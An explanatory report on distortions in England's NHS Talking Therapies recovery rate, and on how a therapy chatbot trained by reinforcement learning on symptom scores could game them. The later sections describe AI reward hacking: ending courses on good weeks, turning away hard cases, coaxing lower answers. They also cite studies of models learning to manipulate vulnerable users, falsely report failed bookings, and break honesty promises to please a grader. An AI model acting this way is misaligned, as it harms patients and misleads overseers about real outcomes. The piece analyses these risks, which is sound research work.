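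The comparison of treatment times is not entirely fair. Everyone in the comparison group had gone on to high-intensity therapy, often because the first treatment had not been enough, whereas some of the blended patients might have recovered with low-intensity help alone. Thew and colleagues therefore also compared the blended patients with everyone who had started stepped care. In that comparison, blended treatment took about as long as stepped care and involved more sessions, but only 22.9% of patients dropped out early, compared with 43.6% in stepped care. Blended treatment looks like a promising way to keep patients with complicated problems in treatment, though the study's ten therapists, who had regular supervision and monthly team meetings, were not a typical workforce.

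Thew and colleagues also collected feedback, which can show benefits that the scales miss. Patients valued how therapists had tailored treatment to them. But only 20 of the 43 gave feedback, and 18 of those had completed treatment, so the feedback largely left out the people most likely to be unhappy with it.

### Keeping patients in treatment

For the most recent evaluation of what services are trying, dated February 2026, Parylo and colleagues interviewed staff at nine services about their efforts to stop patients dropping out. Tower Hamlets in east London ran workshops to introduce people to CBT or counselling before they started. Hampshire drew up an agreement setting out what patients and therapists could expect of each other. Kent and Medway gave people on the waiting list an app with CBT exercises and a chatbot.

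The average gains were small and uncertain. Better information for patients seemed to do more for recovery, while changes in how services operated did more for attendance. The analysis included only nine services, so this pattern may not be reliable.

Some of these measures could improve the figures without improving therapy. In Cornwall, staff telephoned people before their course began, and some realised they were not ready and dropped out, which freed places for others. This may well have been the right decision, but it also removed people who were likely to count as failures. Not every change improved attendance. Missed appointments rose after a service in north-east London began offering most people group therapy first, perhaps because patients had expected to see a therapist alone.

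The Strategy Unit's *Adherence to Talking Therapies Evaluation* (2026), the companion volume of case studies, includes NHS England's warning that services should not "just aim to improve performance on national standards". Checking whether any had done so was outside the evaluation's scope. Parylo and colleagues did not interview patients, check whether therapists delivered treatments as designed or look for unintended effects. Their results therefore provide little evidence on whether keeping people in treatment longer changed what they got from it.

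### Studying what therapists say

Most of this research counts sessions without looking at what anyone said in them. In an early study, Ewbank and colleagues analysed session transcripts, which they could do because the patients had received CBT over the internet in England. They used deep learning, a method in which software learns to recognise patterns from large numbers of examples, to measure how much of each aspect of therapy each patient had received. They then compared these amounts with the patient's results.

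The data came from Ieso Digital Health, a Cambridge company that provided the therapy. It had collected data from 17,500 patients, according to Postelnicu's *Ieso Digital Health applies deep learning to clinical data*. M3 India's *Quantifying the association between psychotherapy content and clinical outcomes using deep learning* (2020) reports that the final analysis covered 14,899 people treated between June 2012 and March 2018. The main outcome was reliable improvement on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, which patients completed before every session.

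Patients were more likely to improve when their therapists made more use of CBT "change methods", techniques meant to change how people think and behave. They were less likely to improve or stay engaged when more of the conversation was unrelated to therapy, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes*. This fits the view that the content of CBT matters, not just the attention patients receive.

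But how the patient is doing may also affect the conversation. A patient who has lost faith in the treatment may prefer to chat about the weekend, and a good therapist might go along with it for a while to keep them from dropping out. Chat would then be associated with poor results without causing them.

The choice of outcome also limits what such a study can find. If Ewan spends a therapy session talking about his brother and his scores stay the same, that session will look like wasted time. A service that cut everything unrelated to improvement on the two scales would risk narrowing its treatment, and a developer who trained a chatbot on the same results would run the same risk.

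Researchers have since extended this approach. *Understanding the relationship between patient language and outcomes* (2020) applied it to what patients wrote, starting with 340 hand-labelled transcripts. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* covers 1,573 sessions and uses a large language model to assess the interaction between therapist and client. Researchers could use the same tools to test for narrowing directly, by measuring whether therapists spent less time on relationships, work and patients' own goals when a service was struggling to meet its target.

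## Influence over the questionnaire scores

The recovery rate relies on what patients report about themselves, usually to the person treating them. A score can therefore fall without any change in health if the patient starts to answer differently. If a patient understates her symptoms by 2 points at both the start and end of treatment, her measured improvement is correct, although she will cross the recovery threshold too easily. If she is candid at the start and understates them by 3 points at the end, her measured improvement is 3 points too large.

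### Which session supplies the first score

The first score usually comes from the assessment, often weeks before treatment begins. Measuring change from that score credits the treatment with any improvement during the wait, including regression to the mean.

Farah is an invented patient whose anxiety is low throughout. She scores 16 on the PHQ-9 at assessment, 13 at her first treatment session and 9 at the end. Her score falls by 7 points from the assessment, which counts as reliable recovery, but by only 4 from the first treatment session, which does not. If her score had already dropped to 9 while she waited for treatment, using the later starting point would exclude her from the recovery rate, because she would not have begun at caseness.

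Researchers compared the two starting points using the records of 12,756 patients who had CBT or counselling for depression at eight London services. The patients had typically waited 4 to 12 weeks between assessment and treatment, and all had attended at least five sessions. For each of the 16 symptoms on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, the researchers estimated whether CBT or counselling had the larger direct effect. When they subtracted the first score from the last, the results from the two starting points correlated at −0.60, so a symptom that seemed to respond better to CBT when measured from one starting point tended to show a better response to counselling when measured from the other.

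The total scores were much steadier. After adjusting for starting scores, the researchers found that CBT patients finished about 0.6 points lower on the GAD-7 than counselling patients when the starting score came from the assessment, and 0.7 points lower when it came from the first treatment session. The choice of starting score matters most when one score is simply subtracted from another without adjustment, which is how the programme calculates reliable improvement.

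The researchers recommend starting from the first treatment session, and comparing each patient's result with what the starting score would predict:

residual = last score − predicted last score

If patients who start on 20 finish on 14 on average, one of them who finishes on 12 has a residual of −2. Using residuals makes comparisons between treatments fairer. But residuals compare patients with one another and average out to zero, so they can't show whether the whole group improved. A good assessment can also help people in itself, and taking the first score later would miss that benefit.

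### Which anxiety questionnaire counts

NHS England calculates recovery from the GAD-7 when the condition-specific scale that should replace it is missing. Whether a patient counts as recovered can therefore depend on one extra form.

Suppose Gareth has social anxiety disorder. During treatment his PHQ-9 score falls from 14 to 7 and his GAD-7 score from 9 to 6. His score on the social anxiety scale, which has a threshold of 19, falls from 42 to 30. He counts as reliably improved but not recovered if that scale is on file, and as reliably recovered if it isn't.

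This case is realistic because people with social anxiety often avoid the situations they fear and may have fairly calm weeks as a result. NHS England warns that a sizeable proportion of patients disabled by social anxiety score below the GAD-7 threshold at assessment.

A therapist might leave out the extra questionnaire because time is short or because nobody has identified the disorder, but the omission may still harm the patient. NHS England reports that patients with social anxiety disorder, PTSD, panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder do better, and that their daily lives improve more, when their therapists use the scale for their disorder. Therapists who use these scales may also be more careful in other ways, so the scales may not explain all of the difference.

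A score can be misleading even when the patient answers the right questionnaire honestly. Someone with PTSD may report fewer intrusive memories because treatment is working, or because they have stopped going anywhere that might trigger one. NHS England advises clinicians to check the answers about avoidance before counting such a decrease as progress.

### How patients come to give their answers

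NHS England prefers patients to complete the questionnaires before a session, ideally online, though clinicians sometimes go through them during the session. In telephone treatment, the practitioner may read the questions aloud. *Using routine outcome measures as clinical process tools* (Faija, Bee and colleagues, 2022) studied transcripts of 16 telephone sessions of guided self-help with 11 practitioners and 11 patients.

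Practitioners often changed the wording of the questionnaire. One PHQ-9 question covers feeling like a failure and having let one's family down, but a practitioner asked only about "feeling bad about yourself". For another question, a practitioner replaced the options "several days" and "more than half the days" with "some days" and "most days". Patients also gave answers that were not on the scale, such as "half the time", and practitioners usually didn't ask what they meant. "Half the time" could be scored as 1 or 2, so three such answers could give the same patient a total of 8 or 11, which fall on either side of the threshold.

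Loose wording can move a score in either direction, and Faija and colleagues do not suggest that anyone was trying to lower scores. They studied only the first two treatment sessions, so the transcripts can't show whether practitioners handled the final questionnaire differently. But in earlier research that Faija and colleagues cite, officials and local managers worried that patients questioned on the spot by telephone might feel pressure to report improvement.

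Patients also think about who will read their answers. In *Complexity and potentials of clinical feedback in mental health*, an interview study of patients who completed similar questionnaires, all participants wanted to be honest, but several feared seeming critical or rude. One man had lost 15 kilograms in a month because he was hardly eating. He took a question about losing control with food to be about overeating, but still gave it a high rating, hoping his therapist would raise the subject.

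A patient may also have reasons to seem worse. *Response processes for patients providing quantitative self-report data* (Grindheim, McAleavey and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 13 patients at a Norwegian addiction clinic as they answered questions from its feedback system. One patient adjusted a rating because they feared treatment would end too soon. In England, that motive would tend to lower the recovery rate.

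In *Cognitive testing of the PHQ-9 for depression screening*, pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya described social pressure over five of the nine questions. Some hesitated to report a loss of interest or energy because it would mean admitting they had failed in their duties as wives and mothers. Such reluctance hides illness, but it does not change the measured improvement if it is equally strong at every session. A wish to please that grows as patients get to know their therapists is a greater risk to the recovery rate.

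Some staff believe treatment does encourage this. Proctor interviewed 15 of the programme's counsellors, and *Slaves to the machine*, an article from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), relays the complaint that clients have to become compliant to produce the required numbers. Fifteen interviews can't show how common this is. The Health Research Authority's *Understanding Meaning of Responses to IAPT Measures, v1* describes a University College London study planned in 2019 to find out what lies behind patients' answers. Eleven years after the programme began, the study's summary said it was still unclear whether changes in scores matched patients' own sense of getting better.

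### Elizabeth Cotton's surveys

The most serious allegation is that managers have asked therapists to falsify data. Elizabeth Cotton, a psychotherapist and researcher at Cardiff Metropolitan University, surveyed 650 of the programme's workers in 2019, and 41% reported being asked to manipulate data about patients' progress. She presented the figure at a British Sociological Association conference in August 2021 and repeated it that October in *Mental health services in the England are being 'Uberised'* (Cotton, 2021). The association's press release (British Sociological Association, 2021) and the article both refer readers to Cotton's website, *The Future of Therapy*, for the survey itself.

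One therapist's manager had advised that they "could complete forms on behalf of clients to get the best results". Another therapist described being told not to upload additional questionnaires showing that a patient had a specific anxiety disorder, so that the service could discharge the patient as recovered. The therapist said people often came back within weeks. Withholding these questionnaires would work for a patient like Gareth, because the calculation would use the GAD-7 instead.

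Cotton also reports that managers encouraged therapists to coach patients towards positive answers and to repeat questionnaires until patients gave them. Repeating a questionnaire gives the patient more chances of a low score, as does timing discharge to a favourable score. It also gives the patient a hint of which answer the therapist wants. When patients left without telling the service, managers encouraged therapists to fill in the data to show a good outcome.

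Neither the press release nor Cotton's article explains how she recruited the 650 workers. More is known about her 2016 survey, which drew 1,500 responses from therapists in the NHS and private practice. The Socialist Health Association's *The Surviving Work Survey* (2016) carried an open invitation to take part anonymously. *Deprofessionalised, downgraded and demoralised*, Cotton's blog post criticising working conditions in mental health, also invited readers to respond, particularly those working for the programme. People with a grievance are more likely to answer invitations like these. If she recruited the 650 workers in the same way, the 2019 survey probably overstates how common the requests were.

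Cotton also openly campaigns against the programme. Surviving Work's *The Future of Therapy* (2017), her collection of writing around the 2016 survey, urges therapists to join a union and presents the programme as part of a government strategy to destroy the welfare state. Her views could have affected who replied, though they don't make the replies false. An anonymous survey may also reveal things that staff would not tell their employer. In the 2016 survey, about 5% of those who had raised concerns at work said they had suffered for it.

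The 41% could be far from the share of the whole workforce that was asked to manipulate data. Health Education England counted the equivalent of 7,135 full-time low- and high-intensity staff in 2019, and about 267 of Cotton's respondents reported such requests. By a rough calculation, the workforce share could be anywhere from about 4%, if nobody else had received one, to about 95%, if everyone who didn't take part had. These limits assume that each full-time equivalent is one person and that every answer is true. Even so, 267 reports would be too many to attribute to one or two rogue managers, although they could come from a small number of services.

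The 41% also counts requests, not altered scores. Some therapists will have refused, and one manager's email could account for twenty reports. Cotton's definition of performance data includes attendance as well as recovery, so some requests may not have involved symptom scores at all. But the figure leaves out any therapist who changed scores without being asked.

*NHS mental health therapists pressurised to exaggerate success rates, expert claims* (Dalton, 2021) reports a reply from Claire Murdoch, the NHS's national mental health director. She said that patients give their views on the service outside treatment sessions, when the therapist is not present, and told therapists with concerns about data to report them to their professional body. Her first point may be a fair answer to the press release, which described the questionnaires as asking for patients' views on the service. But the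 recovery rate is based on symptom questionnaires, not on those views, and in Faija and colleagues' transcripts the practitioners read some of the symptom questionnaires aloud.

### What complete records protect against

The programme's data are still much better than what came before. *Update on the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme in England* reports that the data cover 98.5% of completed courses, compared with less than 40% of patients in earlier services.

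Suppose half of the patients with recorded outcomes recover. If 40% of patients have records, the true recovery rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on what happened to the rest. If 98.5% have records, the range is only 49.3% to 50.8%. A service can therefore no longer gain much by losing the forms of patients who did badly after at least two sessions. Patients' ratings of the service itself lack this protection. Moller and colleagues found that these ratings were favourable in 2017/18, but return rates were low and some of the data were invalid.

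Collecting scores at every session also makes it harder to choose among them afterwards. If a therapist leaves out the final questionnaire, the previous score counts as the final one. To fake a recovery, someone has to enter a false low score, which may look odd after a run of high ones. If a patient's PHQ-9 scores went 17, 16, 17, 16 and then 7, the drop could be genuine, but a supervisor who saw them would have reason to ask about it. When patients enter their own answers online, the therapist has less opportunity to reword the questions or fill in the form for them.

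These safeguards protect against missing scores much better than against false ones. A form that a therapist filled in for an absent patient still counts towards the 98.5%. A patient's record also counts if their social anxiety questionnaire never reached the system, because the GAD-7 takes its place.

### Two patients with the same answers

Two hypothetical patients, Hannah and Iris, both start on 17 on the PHQ-9 and 13 on the GAD-7. At their last session they give identical answers and score 6 and 4. Hannah is sleeping properly and seeing her friends again. Iris feels as bad as ever, but she wants the questions to end, and she has noticed that answering "nearly every day" leads to many more of them, while "several days" lets the conversation move on. Nobody has coached her, and her therapist believes she is better. A chatbot that asks its own questions could teach a patient the same habit.

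Both women count as reliable recoveries, and no analysis of their final answers can tell them apart. Giving Iris the PHQ-9 again in the same setting wouldn't help either. She would need to talk to an independent interviewer who cannot prolong her treatment and has not seen her scores. The interviewer could ask what she did last weekend, when she last saw a friend and how many days of work she had missed. With her permission, the interviewer could also speak to someone who lives with her.

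Such interviews can give very different results from the recovery rate. An independent assessor gave a standard diagnostic interview to 90 of the programme's patients who had made personal injury claims, and found that only a small minority no longer met the criteria for their diagnosis. This result may not apply to other patients, because people who claim for injuries are an unusual group and some may have had a financial reason to report lasting symptoms.

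A private questionnaire would be cheaper, but complete privacy would be unsafe. The PHQ-9 asks about suicidal thoughts, and NHS England requires services to act on any risk that patients report remotely. Someone would therefore have to read Iris's answers, though not necessarily her therapist.

Researchers could also measure the effect across many patients by randomly choosing whether the therapist or an independent clinician sees each patient's answers, and telling the patient which. If scores are lower on average in the therapist group, the difference is an estimate of how much patients lower their scores because their therapist will see them. Comparing that difference at the start and end of treatment would show whether it grows. The experiment would show how much of the average improvement comes from patients changing their answers for their therapist, though it wouldn't identify Iris.

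## AI systems trained on outcome scores

Iris learned to give low answers because they made the questions stop, though nobody meant to teach her that. A company that trains a chatbot on recovery scores could likewise teach it, without meaning to, to draw out answers like hers.

Suppose the chatbot offers guided self-help for up to twelve weeks. It assesses new users and accepts them or sends them elsewhere, leads the conversations, asks the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 questions every week, and can end the course at any point. The company trains it by reinforcement learning. The reward for each course is 1 if the user's last scores meet the programme's original recovery rule, and 0 otherwise. As in England's recovery rate, people whom the chatbot turns away or who leave after one session aren't counted.

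No published system appears to have learned from real patients' final scores in this way. The example is useful because the chatbot controls everything an English service controls, and the company can take those powers away one at a time.

### How training changes the chatbot

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the chatbot handles similar users in slightly different ways. Training uses these differences. After a batch of courses, the training software compares each course's reward with the average, then adjusts the model to make what the chatbot said in above-average courses more likely and what it said in below-average courses less likely. The adjustment applies to everything the chatbot said in a course, so if a user recovers after a useful exercise on sleep and a clumsy joke, both become slightly more likely.

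Over many courses of therapy, the effect of training on the joke mostly cancels out. If the joke makes no difference and appears at random, patients recover no more often than usual after it, so the upward and downward adjustments roughly balance. The effect of natural recovery also mostly cancels out, because it adds luck to every course without favouring one habit over another.

A habit that changes users' answers doesn't cancel out. Suppose that in 10% of courses the chatbot happens to say, just before the last questionnaire, that the user has worked hard and ought to see it in the scores. The remark makes nobody healthier, but some users answer a little more generously. Of those who hear it, 60% count as recovered, compared with 50% of the others. In the simplest model of training, a habit spreads in proportion to the reward that comes with it:

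new share = old share × (average reward with the habit ÷ average reward overall)

The overall average is 0.51, so after one round the share of courses with the remark rises from 10% to 11.8%. It reaches about half after 12 rounds and about 90% after 24. Real training changes the share by different amounts, but in the same direction. The figures would be the same if the remark had really made those extra users well.

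Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general version of this rule. They call any measurable property of a model's responses a trait. For traits visible in the text, the average level *T* changes in one training step by

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*)

Here *s* is how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which training multiplies that response's probability. The covariance is positive when the two tend to be high together. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

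The equation also explains how a useless habit can spread. If the chatbot tells its joke mainly in courses that include the sleep exercise, the joke will become more common along with the exercise. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, they rewarded only the quality of a response. An unrewarded trait still became more common when it tended to occur in better responses, and less common when it tended to occur in worse ones. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, rewarding only correct answers. The equation closely predicted the change in how strongly wrong suggestions influenced the model's answers.

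### Four premises

A lever, in what follows, is anything the chatbot can do that may change who counts as recovered. The distortions seen or suspected in England will carry over to the chatbot if four things are true of a lever:

1. The chatbot controls it.
2. Using it raises the reward.
3. The chatbot sometimes uses it during training.
4. Nothing else penalises its use enough to cancel the gain.

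Training will then reinforce that way of raising the score, whether or not users benefit. This doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but the argument doesn't establish how fast or how far the behavior will spread.

In the toy system, a trait could not spread unless some responses showed it during training, however strongly it would have correlated with quality. This requirement protects better against a scheme that takes several weeks to carry out than against simple habits. It does little to prevent those, because a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and will occasionally produce almost anything a person might say to a patient.

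The size of a penalty matters too. Suppose the company's reviewers read some of the conversations and take away 1 point whenever they find the remark about hard work. The remark adds 0.10 to the average reward, so to stop it from spreading, they must catch it in more than 10% of the courses that contain it. If they catch only blunt versions, subtler ones will keep spreading.

### Models trained on users' approval

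Researchers have already tested something close to this argument, with users' ratings in place of symptom scores. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they longed to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement. The model had almost always responded properly before training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging these users.

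The researchers then made the test more realistic, so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from what they revealed about themselves, and it gave harmful encouragement only to them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

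Two remedies worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but it backfired in a setting where the chatbot had to make bookings with a faulty tool. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. The filter stopped this, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

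These exchanges lasted one or two turns, and another model played the users. The researchers had set up that model to reward bad advice. A real person's PHQ-9 score is surely harder to change. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced no more harm than the short exchanges had.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this reward, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked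 it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much the ratings contributed. It does show how the fourth premise can become true by accident, since the main reward was still there but no longer had enough influence.

A symptom score is a better target than a thumbs-up because it is about the user's life rather than the chatbot. In both cases, though, the reward comes from the person the chatbot is talking to.

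### Turning difficult users away

Whether the chatbot would learn to refuse difficult users depends on what the training software is set to compare each result with. The earlier triage example had two people, a man with long-standing depression and a 25% chance of recovery, and a woman with a recent, mild problem and a 75% chance. The table shows how strongly training would push the chatbot towards accepting people like them. A negative number means it would accept them less often.

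| How training treats refused users | Man (25% chance) | Woman (75% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out and compares results with the overall rate of 50% | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Counts them as not recovered | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Leaves them out and compares results with those of similar users | 0 | 0 |

The first method reproduces the incentive behind England's recovery rate. People like the man produce below-average scores, so the chatbot learns to turn them away. Counting refused users as failures removes that incentive, but the chatbot would then be rewarded for keeping someone with psychosis who needs a specialist team. Comparing each user's outcome with those of similar users gives the chatbot no incentive either to turn people away or to keep them.

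Fair comparison is easy with simulated users because a developer can run the same one eight times and compare the runs. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works this way. A real person goes through a course of treatment only once, so their outcome has to be compared with other people's, and the comparison is fair only to the extent that those people are well matched to them.

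Now suppose the company has a human clinician, rather than the chatbot, decide who starts. The chatbot still leads the first session, and the calculation leaves out anyone who doesn't return for a second. If the man comes back, his course will on average score below the overall rate, and training will make the chatbot less likely to do whatever persuaded him to return. Over time, the chatbot could become worse at keeping people like him without ever refusing anyone. The booking experiment produced a similar result, since a user who gives up on booking never finds out that the tool is broken.

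Case selection therefore also occurs with a chatbot if the chatbot affects who stays, and if training leaves out those who go and scores the rest against a common average. The effect persists without control of intake, but it is weaker because making someone leave is less certain than refusing them.

### Ending the course on a good week

This is probably the easiest of the four distortions to learn. Dana, whose depression never changed, had a 23% chance of a recorded recovery if the service fixed the final week in advance, and a 79% chance if it could stop at her first low score within six weeks. The chatbot only has to learn to end the course when both of the latest scores are below their thresholds. The reward follows immediately, so training doesn't have to connect it to something that happened weeks earlier.

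The size of the gain also matters because rewards are noisy. If ten courses in a batch of 100 contain the remark about hard work, which has a true effect of 10 percentage points, chance alone would make the remark look useless or harmful in about a quarter of such batches. If the chatbot instead stopped at the first low score in ten of 100 courses with users like Dana, the gain of 56 points would almost always show. Noise therefore slows learning much more for habits with small effects than for those with large effects, and good therapy may well consist largely of habits that each have a small effect.

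A fixed end date removes most of the chatbot's control over which score counts, but some remains if the last available score is used when the final one is missing. Suppose users fill in the final questionnaire only when the chatbot reminds them. The chatbot could learn not to send a reminder when the previous week's score was already low. Dana would then have two chances of a low final score instead of one, and her probability of "recovering" would be 40%. The company can prevent this by having separate software send the final questionnaire and by counting a missing one as no recovery.

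Some developers already discourage early endings. *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* (2025) describes a robot that helps people with dementia talk about their memories. The robot loses 200 points if the session ends early and gains 15 when it has used all its memory prompts or reached 50 rounds of conversation. A penalty that large would outweigh almost anything the robot could gain by stopping at a good moment, but it could also teach the robot to keep a tired person talking.

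Stopping can be good for the user, as it can in ordinary therapy. In slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, Slingshot AI says it designed its wellbeing chatbot, Ash, to discourage endless conversations. When someone writes at 3 a.m. that they are tired but want to keep chatting, Ash suggests getting some rest. A flat penalty on stopping would penalize Ash for this, even though it ends only a conversation and not a course of treatment.

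If the chatbot controlled the end date and faced no such penalty, it would very probably learn to stop on good weeks. It would have almost no way to do this if the date were fixed and it couldn't withhold the final questionnaire.

### Talking about what moves the scores

A company can stop the chatbot from deciding intake and discharge, but the chatbot will still shape the content of the conversations. If work on sleep and gloomy thoughts lowers Ewan's scores more than work on the quarrel with his brother, a chatbot trained only on recovery will come to favour those two topics over the quarrel, since the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

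It is unclear how much this would harm users. The same pressure would also lead the chatbot to drop exercises that don't work, which is the best argument for training on outcomes. A chatbot also has more time than a therapist. It could spend twenty hours with Ewan and deal with both problems, while a therapist with eight sessions has to choose between them. But training adjusts one model for everybody, so habits that suit people near the threshold could displace habits that would have helped people far above it, who are unlikely to earn the chatbot a reward either way.

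The chatbot would probably learn to end treatment on good weeks faster than it learned to give better therapy. The first habit could even hinder the second, because once nearly every course gets a 1, the rewards differ little between good and bad therapy and give the chatbot less information about how to improve.

A model can also score much better on average and still make serious errors. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a model that practised on simulated patients to learn how to take a history, propose diagnoses and suggest a first plan. Its score on a clinical checklist rose from 0.379 to 0.706 across 127 scenarios, and the gains carried over when psychiatrists played the patients. But the trained model still left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of simulated intakes and underestimated acute safety risks in 12.9% of the cases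 designed to catch it out. Training may not have caused these errors, and the original model may have made more of them, but a buyer who saw only the average score would not know about them.

Developers can try to protect the clinical content of a model's responses by rewarding several qualities at once. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) combines measures of fluency, relevance and emotional accuracy, because a model trained on a single measure can follow that measure's rules and score well while producing clinically meaningless text. A combined reward is harder to game, but it still omits anything that none of its parts measures.

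The chatbot would therefore almost certainly narrow its content too, because it always controls what is discussed and some topics always move the scores more than others. How much it narrows, and whether that leaves users worse off, depends on how much of what matters to them the two questionnaires measure.

### Influencing the answers

A chatbot that asks the questions itself controls their wording, timing and tone. Practitioners in England changed the wording of the PHQ-9 when giving it by telephone, though as far as anyone knows they didn't mean to affect the scores. A chatbot would produce similar variations by chance, and training would keep those that tended to come before low answers. Changing "several days" to "some days" may shift a score by only a point, but that is enough to move a user who is close to the threshold across it.

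A separate assessor would remove only some of the chatbot's influence over the scores. If another app sends the questionnaire with fixed wording, and the chatbot doesn't see the answers until the course is over, it can't change the questions or choose a good moment to ask them. But it still talks to the user all week, and what it says may affect her answers. For example, it can praise her for having fewer bad days, or suggest that everybody feels worthless now and then.

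Some of this is a normal part of therapy. CBT teaches people to notice that they have more good days than they thought, and a user who has learned this may rate her symptoms lower because she is better, because she now counts differently, or both. A reviewer reading the conversation often could not tell which. An independent interviewer has a better chance, but still relies on the user's account of herself.

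A developer can also reward honesty directly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment in which reinforcement learning rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. With one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the improvement extended to subjects outside the training data and held up better when prompts pushed the model into a bad persona. Results with other models were much weaker. This is some reason to think that rewarding honesty can help counter the pull of an outcome score, but it might not withstand a strong reward for recovery, just as examples of safe behaviour did not in Williams and colleagues' therapy setting.

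The chatbot's influence over users' answers is the distortion most likely to remain after the company removes its other ways of raising scores, because the chatbot can't treat users without talking to them, and their answers supply the scores. Using a separate assessor reduces this influence. The effect on any one user may be small, but when the reward depends on a threshold, a small change can be enough to move a user's score across it.

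### Models that pursue the reward itself

So far the chatbot has learned only habits it happened to try. A more capable model might also work out what scores well with its grader, the process that rates its outputs, and act on that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

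Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

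A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training, although the trend was weaker on some other tasks. Both versions were unfinished, and safety training might have reduced the effect. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training would reliably remove the effect, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards scores as well as one that shares the developer's aims.

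A company might train a therapy chatbot with a fixed end date for treatment and later, after good results, let it decide when to discharge people. A reward-seeking chatbot might then immediately start discharging people in weeks when their symptom scores are low, if it had learned that a low final score is what counts. A chatbot that had only picked up habits in training would have no habit of doing this.

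Training on therapy alone probably wouldn't produce a reward-seeking model. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that reward-seeking benefits most from varied training, because thinking about the grader can help in many different tasks, while a trick learned for one task helps only in that task. Its author warns against taking the details seriously, and some of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as that every attempt is either entirely reward-seeking or not at all. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. A therapy company would usually start from a general-purpose model already trained on many kinds of task, so its chatbot could be reward-seeking before it talks to any patients.

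### Slow outcomes and faster substitutes

In practice, clinical outcomes are a poor training signal because they arrive slowly and carry little information. The 24 rounds in the earlier example would take almost four years if each consisted of eight-week courses and had to finish before the next began. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell markedly after eight weeks among users of a chatbot called Therabot, who spent an average of six hours with it in that time. A recovery reward would reduce those six hours to a single 0 or 1, without showing which minutes had affected the outcome.

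That gives some protection against every distortion described here, since a company can't easily run enough courses of therapy to teach its chatbot subtle tricks. But teaching it subtle therapeutic skills is equally hard, so developers have good reason to look for a quicker signal, and most work published in the past two years has used one.

*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) rewards a counselling model whenever a simulated client's emotional state improves, in proportion to the improvement and up to a maximum of 1. The model gets more reward for moving the counselling forward, especially when the client is feeling good, and a penalty for departing from the planned process. This gives feedback within minutes, but it trains the model to please the simulated client. If that client's mood improves whenever the model agrees with it, training will strengthen agreement. The penalty may prevent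 some of this, although it could also discourage useful digressions.

*PsychAgent* (2026) describes a counselling system designed to keep learning from experience. It improved on measures of both client progress and counsellor skill, with the largest gains in counsellor skill. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025) reports an abandoned plan to use reinforcement learning with scores from other language models as the reward. Training repeatedly failed, partly because the model was small and partly because the researchers struggled to create a smooth reward signal.

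*Slingshot AI Launches Ash* (Pennic, 2025) reports that Ash, a product already on the market, adapts through reinforcement learning on "signals from the conversation". Tech Brew (2025) describes the method as learning from human feedback based on users' interactions. Neither account specifies the signals or mentions symptom scores. Slingshot states that Ash neither diagnoses nor treats, so a recovery rate would be an odd training target.

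Rewarding a chatbot for improving users' mood by the end of each conversation, instead of for recovery, changes which distortions matter. The chatbot would gain little from choosing when to discharge a user, but it could much more easily learn to influence users' answers, because it would get thousands of attempts in the time one course of treatment takes. Later PHQ-9 scores would still be a useful check on real recovery. If mood scores improved but PHQ-9 scores didn't, the company would know it had trained the chatbot on the wrong measure.

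### How a chatbot differs from a therapist

Recovery targets reach therapists in England through managers, appraisals and funding. The money was small even under the 2018 payment rule, and a therapist who thinks the target is silly can disregard these pressures and carry on as before. A chatbot has no salary or fear of a manager, but a reward in training changes the model directly, so the chatbot has no equivalent way to disregard the target.

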